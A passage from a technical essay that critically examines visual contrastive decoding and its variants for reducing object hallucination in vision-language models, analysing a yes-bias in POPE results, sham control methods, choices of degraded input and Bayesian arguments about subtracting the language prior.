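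$$r_{\text{present}} = a + y - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{absent}} = y - a + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $r$ is the rate at which the model says yes to each kind of question.

On POPE, a hallucination is a yes to a question about an absent object. By that measure, VCD made the model hallucinate almost four times as often on the random COCO questions. Accuracy still rose because the model also said yes to more of the objects that were present, gaining 8.7 points on those and losing 5.7 on absent ones. On the adversarial GQA questions, where the model already said yes more than half the time, it gained 6.4 points on present objects and lost 12.2 on absent ones.

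The COCO result also depends on the share of questions that ask about objects in the picture. With the rates in the table, VCD raises accuracy only if that share is at least 40%. If it were 25%, VCD would lower accuracy from 92.5% to 90.4%.

Yin and colleagues also counted the answers that changed, and in every set VCD turned far more noes into yeses than the reverse. They attribute its gains on POPE to the models' bias towards no in most of the sets, which means a push towards yes usually helps. Under greedy decoding, however, VCD lowered accuracy on all six sets of A-OKVQA and GQA questions for both the 7B and the 13B LLaVA-1.5, and raised the 7B model's average over the three COCO sets only from 85.5% to 85.6%. Leng and colleagues, who used sampling, had found gains in every combination they tried.

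### Why the model answers no to the noised image

The push towards "Yes" comes from the degraded run. With the noised image, LLaVA-1.5 answers "Yes" to only 28.2% of the random COCO questions. It mostly misses objects that are there, and it affirms slightly fewer absent objects than it does with the clear image.

The effect on the corrected answer is easiest to see in the margin of yes over no. With a contrast strength of 1, VCD doubles the clear-run margin and subtracts the degraded-run margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question is about a chair and the picture has no chair. The model leans slightly towards no with the clear image, for a margin of −0.4, and strongly towards no with the noised one, for a margin of −2.0. The corrected margin is

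$$2 \times (-0.4) - (-2.0) = +1.2$$

and a correct no becomes a false yes. In general, a no flips whenever the degraded margin is more than twice as negative as the clear one, as long as yes survives the cut-off.

This is hard to reconcile with VCD's premise that noise amplifies hallucination. Yin and colleagues suggest instead that noise hides parts of the picture at random and the model answers from what is left. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 is asked how many uncut fruits an image shows. It wrongly answers four with the clear image, then three, two and zero with 100, 300 and 500 steps of noise. VCD still gives four. Yin and colleagues think the model fails because it can't connect the word "uncut" to what it sees, which subtracting a language prior wouldn't fix. One example can't establish how common such errors are.

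They go too far in writing that most of the answers from degraded images were wrong, since they report accuracies of 76.7% and 71.5% for those answers.

Both accounts of noise could be right, because a model that can't see clearly defaults to different answers in captions and in yes/no questions. A model describing a blurred scene has to write something and is likely to name common objects, so subtracting that run would penalise those objects, as Leng and colleagues intended. A model asked whether a noisy image contains a chair can sensibly answer "no" if it can't make one out, so subtracting that run penalises "no". The finding by Leng and colleagues about common objects in distorted photos therefore doesn't carry over to POPE, the yes/no benchmark on which they reported their largest set of results.

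The noised image is also a poor negative control on the GQA questions, because the degraded run doesn't share the clear run's bias. On the adversarial questions, the model leans towards yes with the clear image and towards no with the noised one, so subtraction makes the existing bias worse. The noised image also keeps some visual evidence, since the model still reaches 71.5% accuracy with it on questions where guessing would get 50%. Some of that accuracy could come from knowing which objects are common, but this knowledge should help less on the adversarial questions, which ask about absent objects that would fit the scene.

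### How the cut-off makes sampling less random

Sampling lowers scores on yes/no questions. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 87.1% with greedy decoding and 83.6% with sampling, and Qwen-VL scored 86.0% and 85.2%.

Yin and colleagues show how the cut-off recovers some of these points with the question "Is there a cell phone in the image?" LLaVA-1.5 gives no, the correct answer, a probability of 91.2% and yes a probability of 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers correctly, while sampling goes wrong 8.8% of the time. The cut-off, with $\beta = 0.1$, keeps an answer only if its probability is at least

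$$0.1 \times 91.2\% = 9.12\%$$

"Yes" falls just below the cutoff, so the program deletes it and sampling can only produce "No." The noised image does not contribute to this improvement.

The model's confidence in the example is only just above the 91% mark, beyond which the cut-off removes every other answer. If the model had given "yes" a probability of 20%, the threshold would have been 8%, and "yes" would have kept its 20% chance of being sampled. The cut-off therefore reduces sampling to greedy decoding only on questions where the model is confident, and leaves sampling on the rest unchanged. On the random COCO questions, sampling with the cut-off and no contrast scored 85.4%, about halfway between plain sampling and greedy decoding.

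VCD with sampling reached 87.8% on the same questions, which leaves 2.4 points unexplained. The shift towards "yes" probably explains some of them, because VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.8% to 46.4%, while the cut-off alone left it unchanged.

Some of the gain may also come from a lower effective sampling temperature, which the comparisons by Yin and colleagues don't isolate. VCD doubles the clear-run logits before subtracting the degraded-run logits, and this doubling has the same effect as halving the temperature. Even if the degraded run gave every token the same score, and so contributed nothing, a model split 80% to 20% between two answers would end up split 94% to 6%. A sampling baseline at half the usual temperature would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

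### Three sham methods

Yin and colleagues built three methods that serve as controls, much like sham operations in medicine, which omit the step that is supposed to heal. Each method reproduces one side effect of VCD without a second run, so none can contrast a clear image with a degraded one.

- Prompt-based adjustment adds the sentence "Answer Yes if possible" to the question.
- Output layer modification changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no differ by less than a threshold $\tau$.
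- The third method samples with the plausibility cut-off alone.

The paper's text describes $\tau$ only as a control on how close a call must be. *Rethinking CD* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which reproduces and extends the experiments, takes the value 0.5 from the original code. If yes and no are the only candidates, the model then answers yes whenever it gives yes a probability above 25%, instead of the usual 50%. This is equivalent to adding about 1.1 to the yes margin on every question, whatever the image. The close-call rule therefore imitates a VCD whose contrast favours yes by the same amount each time.

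The next table compares the two yes-favouring shams with VCD on the COCO questions, for LLaVA-1.5 7B with greedy decoding. Cells with three figures show the random, popular and adversarial sets in that order. The rates for present and absent objects again come from the formula above.

| Method | Accuracy | Yes when present | Yes when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 / 85.8 / 83.6 | 76% | 2.1 / 4.6 / 9.0 |
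| VCD | 88.6 / 86.2 / 81.9 | 85% | 7.8 / 12.6 / 21.2 |
| Prompt asking for yes | 87.6 / 86.2 / 83.7 | 78% | 2.6 / 5.4 / 10.3 |
| Close calls become yes | 89.6 / 87.3 / 83.6 | 84% | 4.6 / 9.2 / 16.5 |

The close-call rule beat VCD on all three sets, giving almost as many correct "Yes" answers and clearly fewer false ones. The prompt had only a small effect on this model, but it raised the 13B model from 86.7% to 90.2% on the random set, where VCD reached 89.2%. On Qwen-VL, the prompt scored 87.3%, the rule 88.2% and VCD 87.7%.

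A better balance of yes and no answers doesn't fully explain the changes in accuracy. On the random A-OKVQA questions, the 7B model said yes 45.1% of the time. VCD raised this to 52.0% and the close-call rule to 51.3%, so both ended near the true 50%. Accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.0% with the rule but fell to 86.8% with VCD. Here, VCD seems to have been a worse way to choose which answers to change than the model's own uncertainty.

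The GQA results are less favourable to the sham rule. On the popular set, it scored 79.8% and VCD scored 82.5%. Both methods produced yes answers for about 92% of the objects that were present, but the rule also produced them for 32.7% of the absent objects, compared with 26.6% for VCD. The rule had moved the model further towards yes, so a smaller $\tau$ might have closed the gap. A fairer comparison would adjust $\tau$ until both methods gave the same share of yes answers, and then compare how many of those answers were correct.

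Yin and colleagues tested the cut-off alone with sampling on the GQA questions, where the model's answers were closer to balanced and a push towards yes should help less. Across three models and three sets, the cut-off alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, averaging 1.4, while the full VCD raised it by 1.3 to 2.8, averaging 2.0. They describe the gain from the cut-off as about 2.5% and nearly all of what contrastive decoding achieves, but their figures support a share closer to 70%. The share varies a lot between datasets. On A-OKVQA, the cut-off alone beat VCD on all three sets for the 7B model, and on the random COCO questions it accounted for less than half of the gain.

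### Losses on MME and in captions

If VCD helps mainly where a model says no too often, it shouldn't help on tasks without that bias. Yin and colleagues tested this on captions and on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions where they found that the model's answers initially favored neither yes nor no. Higher is better in the MME columns, which give perception and cognition scores, and lower is better in the CHAIR columns, which measure hallucination in the captions.

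| Method | MME perception | MME cognition | CHAIR$_s$ | CHAIR$_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1475 | 350 | 21.6% | 7.2% |
| Greedy with VCD | 1390 | 295 | 25.4% | 8.1% |
| Sampling | 1282 | 287 | 23.2% | 7.7% |
| Sampling, cut-off alone | 1392 | 303 | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| Sampling with VCD | 1362 | 279 | 25.8% | 8.3% |

Under greedy decoding, VCD made every score worse. I think the comparison between the last two rows is more useful. Both methods sample and use the cut-off, so the difference between them is due to the contrast, which lowers the score in all four columns. The same was true on two other benchmarks, one for captions of unusual objects and one for open-ended answers. Compared with the sampling baseline, the cut-off alone improved perception by 110 points and VCD improved it by 80, so a comparison of only VCD and the baseline would wrongly credit the contrast with an 80-point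 gain.

The caption losses challenge VCD more directly than the POPE results do, because captioning has no "Yes" answers for VCD to favour. But the results don't include caption lengths, which can change CHAIR scores considerably. They also conflict with Favero and colleagues' experiments, in which a constant contrast reduced hallucinated objects in LLaVA's captions without reducing coverage. Those experiments removed the image instead of adding noise, and skipped the correction whenever the model was confident. Either difference might explain the conflict.

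Bendre and colleagues ran a partial replication with greedy baselines, including on newer models. They allowed captions of up to 1,024 tokens, which probably explains why their CHAIR scores are so much higher. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, 57.4% of captions contained a hallucinated object with sampling, 57.2% with VCD, 53.4% with the cut-off alone and 50.0% with greedy decoding. The order was the same for Qwen2.5-VL, at 31.2%, 28.8%, 23.5% and 22.8%. For InternVL3, the score was 33.5% for sampling with or without VCD, and 29.4% for greedy decoding. They also measured word overlap between outputs and found that text sampled with the cut-off at its usual setting was already closer to greedy text than to ordinary samples.

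### How much a matching score proves

Yin and colleagues published their study at NeurIPS, and two 2026 papers have built on it. Bendre and colleagues support its conclusion. Chen and colleagues accept that POPE scores can't distinguish better vision from a tendency to answer "Yes", but they don't dismiss contrastive decoding as a whole.

The sham methods show that a gain on POPE is poor evidence that VCD works as intended, because methods that can't work that way produce the same gain. The contrast may still carry information about the image, since methods that change different answers can have the same accuracy. Suppose a model answers no by a narrow margin to 100 questions, and the object is present in 60 of them. A rule that changes all 100 answers to yes corrects 60 and adds 40 hallucinations, for a net gain of 20 correct answers. A method that changed only 20 answers, all about objects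 that are present, would also gain 20 but add no hallucinations.

The close-call rule works because it changes the "No" answers in which the clear run had the least confidence, and that confidence depends on the image. Confidence in "No" should be lower when an object is present but small than when it is absent. The rule therefore does use the image, though only once. To justify the extra computation, the second run has to be better than the first run's confidence at selecting which answers to change.

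Let $M$ be the clear-run margin of yes over no, and let $D$ be the contrast for yes minus the contrast for no. The corrected margin is then $M + \alpha D$. If $D$ is the same for every question, VCD only moves the threshold. VCD can tell present objects from absent ones better than the clear run does only if $D is larger for present objects than for absent ones. An average shift towards yes can occur in either case, because the average does not show how $D$ varies between questions.

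The rates for present and absent objects come closer to answering this than accuracy does, and for VCD they are mostly discouraging. VCD does worse on COCO than the close-call rule. Bendre and colleagues found that adding the best single constant to the yes margin on the COCO questions reached 86.86%, against 85.49% for greedy decoding, and beat VCD and the other two contrastive methods they tested. Both they and Chen and colleagues also measured $D$ or close equivalents, and found little sign that VCD's contrast favours objects that are present.

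But the result may not extend to every contrastive method. Chen and colleagues compared several on POPE, including AvisC, which alters the image information inside the model for its second run, based on where the model's attention goes.

| Method | Accuracy | Yes when present | Yes when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.12% | 74.36% | 8.11% |
| VCD | 83.14% | 76.64% | 10.36% |
| AvisC | 84.49% | 76.02% | 7.04% |

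VCD raised the rate of "Yes" answers for both present and absent objects and left accuracy unchanged. AvisC raised the rate for present objects and lowered it for absent ones. Moving the threshold for "Yes" can't do this, because it shifts both rates in the same direction. The cut-off might, since it removes sampling errors in both directions. The baseline of 83.12% is closer to Yin and colleagues' sampling scores on COCO than to their greedy scores, so I would want to compare AvisC with the cut-off alone before crediting its contrast with the whole improvement.

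The shift doesn't always go towards yes, either. In experiments by Favero and colleagues, contrasting with a missing image reduced excess yes answers. Contrasting would have a real advantage over a fixed rule, which needs someone to choose the direction in advance, if the degraded run reliably had the same bias as the clear one. But with a noised image on the GQA questions, the degraded run had the opposite bias, and VCD pushed the answers the wrong way.

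## The case that everything depends on how the image is degraded

Noise could be a poor control even if subtracting a control is a sound idea. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024) take roughly this view in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, arguing that disturbing the whole image often fails to bring out the hallucinations that the subtraction should remove, and adds random errors. Other researchers have tried blank images, edited images, and images with only certain regions removed.

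A good control removes the visual evidence and changes nothing else. Both requirements fit into the earlier algebra. Let the clear-run margin be $P+V$, the prior plus the image's contribution. Let the degraded run return $P'+sV$, where $s$ is the share of the visual evidence that survives and $P'$ is the prior as it appears on the degraded input. The corrected margin is then

$$P + \alpha(P-P') + \left[1+\alpha(1-s)\right]V$$

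An ideal control removes all the visual evidence ($s=0$) and leaves the prior unchanged ($P'=P$). In the earlier fork example, the prior favours yes by 0.5 and a picture without a fork shifts the margin by −0.3. With $\alpha=1$, an ideal control brings the margin to −0.1, a correct no. The false yes remains if the prior is intact but more than a third of the evidence survives, or if no evidence survives but the prior in the degraded run is below 0.4. Stronger degradation usually lowers $s$, but it also makes the input less familiar to the model, so $P'$ can drift away from $P$.

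| Second run | Removes | Leaves | Also changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Fine detail first, then shapes | Large objects and layout, unless the noise is heavy | Texture, which no longer resembles a photo |
| Downsampled image | Fine detail | Colours, layout, large shapes | Fairly little |
| Blank image | Everything in the picture | The question and the text so far | Shows the model an empty scene |
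| No image tokens | Everything in the picture | The question and the text so far | The length and format of the input |
| Image edited to include the object | Whatever the editor paints over | The rest of the scene | Adds evidence for the object |
| Least attended image tokens only | The regions the model draws on for the next word | Background and context | Leaves gaps in the image |
| Masked evidence | The regions that match the question | Most of the picture | Adds a noisy patch |

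### Evidence that survives

Huo and colleagues examined the answers models give from degraded inputs alone. Noise did little damage on yes/no questions, and the right answer usually still had the highest probability. Subtracting the output from such an input cancels part of the evidence for the right answer.

Partial survival of the visual evidence also changes what the contrast measures. A bus that fills the frame may remain recognisable under noise that hides a fork at the edge of a table. The fork would then have the larger contrast, although the bus has much better visual support. The contrast would reflect how easily noise destroys the evidence for an object rather than how strong that evidence is.

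Low resolution has a similar effect, and *SECOND* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses it on purpose. The method starts with a small version of the picture and adds finer patches in stages, in the regions that received the most attention. It then contrasts the later stages with the earlier ones, which measures the effect of fine detail rather than of the whole image. On COCO questions, patch selection alone raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 87.7% to 88.6%, and the contrast raised it further to 89.7%. The printed recall and accuracy imply that the contrast increased yes answers from 80.1% to 85.1% for present objects and from 2.9% to 5.7% for absent ones, so contrasting with low resolution still shifts answers towards yes.

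In a long caption, removing the image from the second run doesn't remove all the visual evidence. The run's input still includes the earlier words of the caption, which the model generated with the image as input. For example, after "a skier in a green jacket is holding two", a text-only run can predict "poles" quite well.

In *CRoPS*, Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026) measured this with the Hellinger distance between predictions with and without the image. Like Favero and colleagues, they found that the distance falls as the caption gets longer. They concluded that the text-only run becomes too similar to the clear run to be useful, and derived that M3ID's correction disappears as the distance approaches zero.

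The derivation leaves out M3ID's rising contrast strength. Under M3ID's own mixture equation, the gap between the runs shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$, while the strength is $e^{\lambda t}-1$. Their product is

$$(e^{\lambda t}-1)\,e^{-\lambda t}\,(\ell^*-\ell_{\text{none}}) = (1-e^{-\lambda t})(\ell^*-\ell_{\text{none}})$$

which grows with $t$. The correction disappears only if the gap shrinks faster than M3ID assumes. Still, multiplying a tiny gap by a large number also multiplies any error in it, so leaked evidence is a real problem for text-only controls.

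### Changes other than the loss of evidence

A blank image shows an empty scene, so a "no" to a question about an object could come from the model reading the image correctly rather than from its language prior, as with the noised run.

Removing the image tokens avoids this, but some models respond badly. Lee, Tsai and Chiu (2024), in *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*, recorded the answers to yes/no questions in each second run. Without an image, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL still answered yes or no. InstructBLIP mostly produced something else, so its output without an image is not a good guide to the prior it uses when it does answer.

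A severe degradation can also remove the cause of a hallucination, which makes the hallucination look visually supported, as in the earlier example of the chair and the dining table. Anand and colleagues counted hallucinated objects that often appear with dining tables, such as people, cups and bottles. M3ID, which removes the image, left more of these hallucinations than methods that keep part of the image. This is the expected result, but people and cups are common objects in general, so the count doesn't isolate the effect of the table.

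Huo and colleagues argue that the second run should therefore ideally suppress the true object and favour objects that commonly accompany it. When they dropped all the image tokens early in processing, the model lost the context it needed and produced what they call "aimless" hallucinations. By this standard, a control should keep the table and remove only the evidence about the chair.

### Four degradations compared

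Lee and colleagues compared noise and image removal with two degradations of their own. Downsampling shrinks the picture by a factor of 32 on each side and then enlarges it again, so a photo of 640 by 480 pixels keeps only 20 by 15 pixels of detail. Image editing uses InstructPix2Pix, a model that changes pictures according to written instructions, to insert the object named in the question.

Editing the image to add the object in question is closer to a positive control, a run in which the cause is known to be present. If the picture already contains a car, adding one should change little, and the contrast should be near zero. If it doesn't, the edited picture should make the model answer yes more firmly, so subtracting its output pushes the original answer towards no. In principle, present objects therefore get a more favourable contrast than absent ones, as a useful correction requires.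 This depends on the editor succeeding and on the question naming something to insert.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the average over the three POPE sets before the slash and MME after it.

| Second run | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 77.0 / 68.8 | 81.2 / 70.5 | 84.0 / 72.0 |
| Noise | 81.4 / 72.0 | 83.7 / 73.3 | 85.4 / 74.7 |
| No image | 83.9 / 74.2 | 85.1 / 73.2 | 85.9 / 73.3 |
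| Downsampled | 83.4 / 72.4 | 84.9 / 76.5 | 86.3 / 76.4 |
| Edited | 84.3 / 74.7 | 82.3 / 74.8 | 83.6 / 76.3 |
| All four, weighted by entropy | 85.8 / 77.4 | 85.1 / 76.4 | 86.3 / 74.9 |

No degradation was best in every case. Editing was the best single choice for InstructBLIP but lowered Qwen-VL's POPE score. Downsampling beat noise in all 12 combinations of model and question set, though sometimes by less than a point. This supports the view that noise is a poor choice but doesn't establish which degradation to use instead.

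The gains over the baseline are less certain. LLaVA-1.5's baseline score on the random POPE questions is 83.2%, which is close to what other researchers get with sampling and well below the 87% to 89% they get with greedy decoding. Lee and colleagues also set the plausibility cut-off $\beta$ to 0.2, which removes the rival answer whenever the model is more than about 83% confident. Some of the improvement in every row probably comes from making sampling less random, which should matter less for comparisons between the rows.

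Lee and colleagues compared the second runs using the probabilities for the first word of each answer, with the model always choosing the most probable word. They measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly, and the Hellinger distance from the clear run. Noise and downsampling gave similar entropy for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, and for LLaVA-1.5 both stayed close to the clear run. Editing gave low entropy on POPE because the model assigned a high probability to the inserted object being present. On MME, where the editor often failed to make the requested change, the edited run stayed close to the clear one.

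They also counted the answers each method corrected and spoiled. For InstructBLIP, all four methods corrected more than they spoiled, but noise and downsampling spoiled more than the other two. Editing spoiled the fewest adversarial answers for InstructBLIP and the most for Qwen-VL. For InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, the degradations mostly corrected different questions. If the second run returned the same language prior whatever the degradation, the degradations should have corrected largely the same questions.

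Lee and colleagues take high entropy as a sign that a degraded image will induce hallucinations, and weight the contrasts accordingly. But a strong prior gives low entropy, because the model confidently prefers one answer. A run split evenly between yes and no has high entropy, yet subtracting it leaves the greedy answer unchanged. Entropy therefore doesn't measure how well a run isolates the prior. The weighting may still be useful, since it had the best overall average, 83.3% against 82.4% for downsampling alone.

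### Keeping the image tokens that matter least

Self-introspective decoding, the method of Huo and colleagues, builds its second run inside the language model. Each image token represents a region of the picture and passes through many layers along with the text. After an early layer $i$, the method scores each image token $v$ by the attention it receives from the latest text token, averaged over the layer's $H$ attention heads:

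$$S(v) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_i^{(h)}(\text{latest token}, v)$$

For the remaining layers, it then keeps only the tokens with the lowest scores. If the question is about a cup in the foreground, the second run is left mainly with background. The selection changes with every word the model writes.

The first few layers still process the whole image, so the text tokens absorb some of the scene before the method removes the image tokens for the important regions. This gives the model context for plausible mistakes. Removing the image tokens at a later layer lets the text tokens absorb more of the scene, and if the removal comes too late, the second run resembles the run on the clear image.

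Huo and colleagues tested the selection by asking yes/no questions with only the lowest-scoring tokens, and accuracy fell to nearly 50%. On balanced questions, this means the model says yes about equally often whether the object is present or absent, so its final answers contain almost no evidence about the object. The experiment is a good test of the first requirement but not of the second, since a model that always answered no would also score 50%.

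With greedy decoding on COCO, self-introspective decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 88.8% to 89.3% on the random questions and from 79.3% to 83.3% on the adversarial ones. VCD scored 87.8% and 80.9%. A comparison under sampling, without the plausibility cut-off, is more informative and provides some of the best evidence that the choice of second run matters. On the random questions, plain sampling scored 84.9%, VCD 83.3% and self-introspective decoding 87.2%. Both methods double the clear-run logits, so a lower effective temperature can't explain why one helped and the other hurt.

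Other groups found smaller differences. Anand and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with the cut-off in place, and self-introspective decoding and VCD scored almost the same on POPE, at 82.7% and 82.6%. The gap was larger for captions, of which 48.9% contained a hallucinated object with self-introspective decoding and 53.3% with VCD.

Greedy baselines also differ across papers. On the adversarial COCO questions, Huo and colleagues report 79.3% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, whereas Yin and colleagues report 83.6%. VCD raised the score in Huo's tests and lowered it in Yin's, but did the opposite on the random questions. The prompts or settings may differ, and until someone explains the gap, a difference of one or two points between methods tested in different papers means little.

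### Masking only the evidence

Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion*, also want to remove only the relevant parts of the picture, but they find them with a separate model, BLIP-ITM, which scores how well text matches an image. Its layers provide attention maps $\hat{A}_1,\dots,\hat{A}_L$ that show which regions correspond to the question. The consensus map takes the lowest value at each point, and a threshold $\tau$ turns it into a mask:

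$$M = \min(\hat{A}_1,\dots,\hat{A}_L), \qquad \text{mask} = 1 \text{ where } M \ge \tau$$

The method masks a region only if every layer attends to it. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it would mask a region scoring 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in three layers, but not one scoring 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. This is meant to delete the minimum evidence and leave the rest of the scene intact.

The method then adds noise inside the mask. Jiang and colleagues contrast this noise with ordinary Gaussian noise, which they say produces unnatural images that models tend to ignore. But their equation mixes the original image with Gaussian noise in the same way VCD's does after many stages, so the real difference is where each method adds the noise.

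This negative path is half of Positive-and-Negative Decoding (PND). The positive path strengthens the regions that receive high attention on average, and the final score is

$$\ell_{\text{PND}} = \ell_{\text{clear}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{positive}} - \gamma\,\ell_{\text{negative}}$$

On adversarial POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 78.5% without PND and 84.0% with it, compared with 81.1% for VCD. The negative path alone reached 82.2%. The positive path alone reached 83.1%, so most of the improvement doesn't require a control. The comparison between the negative path and VCD isn't exact. If the ablation simply sets $\alpha$ to zero, it subtracts the degraded-image run from one copy of the clear run, whereas VCD subtracts it from two.

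Jiang and colleagues call their baseline greedy decoding, but its 83.0% accuracy on the random questions is much closer to other papers' sampling scores than to their greedy scores. That accuracy also doesn't match the printed precision and recall, which imply about 90% on a balanced set. The adversarial baseline's figures are consistent with each other. On the adversarial questions, the share of false yes answers fell from 15% to 8% or 9%, depending on which of PND's printed figures one uses. On the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, adversarial accuracy rose only from 86.5% to 87.3%.

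The share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51% to 46%, while with VCD it stayed at 51%. The mask may be responsible, but BLIP-ITM also adds information about which parts of the image are relevant. Masking a random region of the same size would help separate the two effects, but the main ablation doesn't include this test.

The mask can also cover misleading evidence. If someone asks about a frisbee and the picture contains only a round plate, the attention maps may highlight the plate. Masking the plate removes the reason for the false "yes", so the contrast favours "yes", just as it would for a real frisbee.

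### Removing text as well as image

CRoPS responds to the leak through the text by using two second runs. The first keeps all the text and the least attended image tokens, as in self-introspective decoding. The second has no image and also loses the text tokens to which the model pays most attention, whether they come from the prompt or from the caption so far. These are often position words such as "left" and "nearby". Anand and colleagues call both runs hallucinated models and subtract them together:

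$$\log p = (1+\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\log p_{\text{clear}} - \alpha_1\log p_{\text{image-poor}} - \alpha_2\log p_{\text{text-poor}}$$

Here $\alpha_1$ is 1 and $\alpha_2$ rises with the number of tokens $t$ as $e^{0.02t}-1$, though the printed algorithm swaps the two weights. There is a larger inconsistency in how the text is cut. In the main equation, the run keeps $\eta(t) = 10 + 30(1-e^{-0.001t})$ text tokens, or about 13 after 100 tokens, but in the algorithm it removes that many and keeps the rest. Keeping 13 would leave the model with a handful of disconnected words, which is far less like anything it normally reads than the caption with many small gaps that would remain after removing 13.

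The distance between the text-poor run and the clear run no longer falls as the caption grows, so the two runs remain different. But damaging an input in almost any way increases this distance, so the result doesn't show that what remains is the prior.

In an ablation with LLaVA-1.5 7B, plain sampling put a hallucinated object in 57.0% of captions. Subtracting a run without an image lowered this to 45.4%, and also removing text chosen by attention from that run lowered it to 43.2%. Removing the same amount of text at random instead gave 50.7%. Random removal cancelled part of the benefit of removing the image, so a more damaged control isn't necessarily better. Even so, random removal did better than plain sampling, perhaps because the large weights on the clear run make sampling less random.

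With both second runs, CRoPS reached 39.5%, and its captions mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present, 76.3% against 75.0%. On POPE, the average accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 81.7% to 83.9%. The baseline is nucleus sampling, which draws from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Anand and colleagues give no greedy results, but they report 50.7% for beam search, a largely deterministic method that keeps several candidate captions and picks the most probable. Reduced randomness therefore probably can't account for the whole improvement in captions. The improvement is smaller on newer models, where the figure fell from 33.2% to 26.9% for Qwen2-VL and from 37.4% to 33.2% for LLaVA-NeXT.

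### A blank image and the more informative segment

In *Watch Closely*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) use a blank image as the control and also try to improve the clear run. Their method, Hallucination Disentangled Decoding (HDD), first uses a segmentation model to outline the objects in the picture. It then puts the largest 5% of the outlined regions into one image and everything else into another, where small objects may be easier to recognise without the large ones.

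The model processes the original, the two segments and the blank image. HDD then measures how far each segment's predictions are from the blank run's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It selects the segment with the larger divergence, on the theory that it contains more useful information. With $\delta$ as the difference between the two divergences, the formula simplifies to

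$$\ell_{\text{HDD}} = (1+\alpha)\left[(1-\delta)\,\ell_{\text{clear}}+\delta\,\ell_{\text{segment}}\right]-\alpha\,\ell_{\text{blank}}$$

If both segments are equally far from the blank, $\delta$ is zero and HDD is the same as VCD with a blank image. The distances were nearly equal for almost half of the POPE questions. Ma and colleagues explain that when the object is absent, both segments produce nearly the same predictions as the blank. If so, the model treats a blank image much like an ordinary picture that lacks the object, which makes it harder to interpret the blank run as showing only the model's prior.

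The baseline is greedy decoding on COCO, beam search on A-OKVQA and sampling on GQA. On COCO, HDD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 90.1% on the random questions and from 81.1% to 83.3% on the adversarial ones. VCD scored 88.7% and 81.4% on the same two sets. On GQA's random questions, HDD gained 6.0 points over sampling, more than four times its gain over greedy decoding on COCO.

Ma and colleagues also varied the contrast strength under sampling. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and the share of yes answers.

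| Contrast strength $\alpha$ | Accuracy | Yes when present | Yes when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 83.3% | 73.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.2 | 88.1% | 82.7% | 6.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| 1.0 | 88.9% | 90.6% | 12.8% |

Most of the gain appears at $\alpha = 0.2$, where the blank image has little weight and the segments and the cut-off are already in use. Increasing $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1.0 raises correct yes answers by 7.9 points and false ones by 6.3. A blank image therefore produces much the same shift towards yes as noise does, at least on these questions.

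When captions were limited to 64 tokens, HDD with beam search lowered the share of captions containing a hallucinated object from 20.8% to 18.4%, while VCD raised it to 22.4%. The ablations don't separate the blank image from the segments, so either could be responsible.

### Testing the control itself

Scores alone can't establish that a design has escaped the trade-off. *Breaking the Illusion* mainly reports scores. Its attention measurements suggest that models neglect the image in later layers, but they come from the run with the clear image, and the main paper doesn't examine the answers from the masked image. The accuracy test by Huo and colleagues and the distances reported by Lee and colleagues and in CRoPS mostly address leftover evidence.

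Fewer tests address the unfamiliar input. InstructBLIP's non-answers are an obvious failure, but a model can answer yes or no and still use a different prior from its usual one. The rewording test described earlier could detect that.

Ma and colleagues did something close to this with a picture of a small car. When they changed the opening words of the prompt from "In this picture," to "On the road," the model's score for "car" rose both with the picture and with a blank image. This is encouraging, but a single picture can't show whether the two increases are generally about equal, as the subtraction requires.

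## The case that the prior is useful and should not be subtracted

Even if VCD's control were perfect, subtracting the language prior could still do harm, because most of that prior is knowledge. It includes grammar and common sense, and it often gives the right answer on ordinary pictures. Leng and colleagues themselves call these priors "generally useful". If the model already balances its prior against the image reasonably well, subtraction can upset that balance.

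### What the formula does to a model that is already right

Bayes' rule gives the correct balance. Let $\pi(w)$ be the prior probability of an answer $w$, and let $L(w)$ be its likelihood, meaning how probable the image would be if $w$ were true. A model that weighs both correctly has $p_{\text{clear}} \propto L\,\pi$. Suppose also that the degraded run returns exactly $\pi$. VCD then gives

$$p_{\text{VCD}} \;\propto\; \frac{p_{\text{clear}}^{\,1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{degraded}}^{\,\alpha}} \;\propto\; \frac{(L\,\pi)^{1+\alpha}}{\pi^{\alpha}} \;=\; L^{1+\alpha}\,\pi$$

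As in the earlier algebra, contrastive decoding counts the prior once and the evidence $1+\alpha$ times, which overweights the evidence if the model had already balanced the two correctly. With $\alpha = 1$, the model answers as if it had seen two independent images providing the same evidence.

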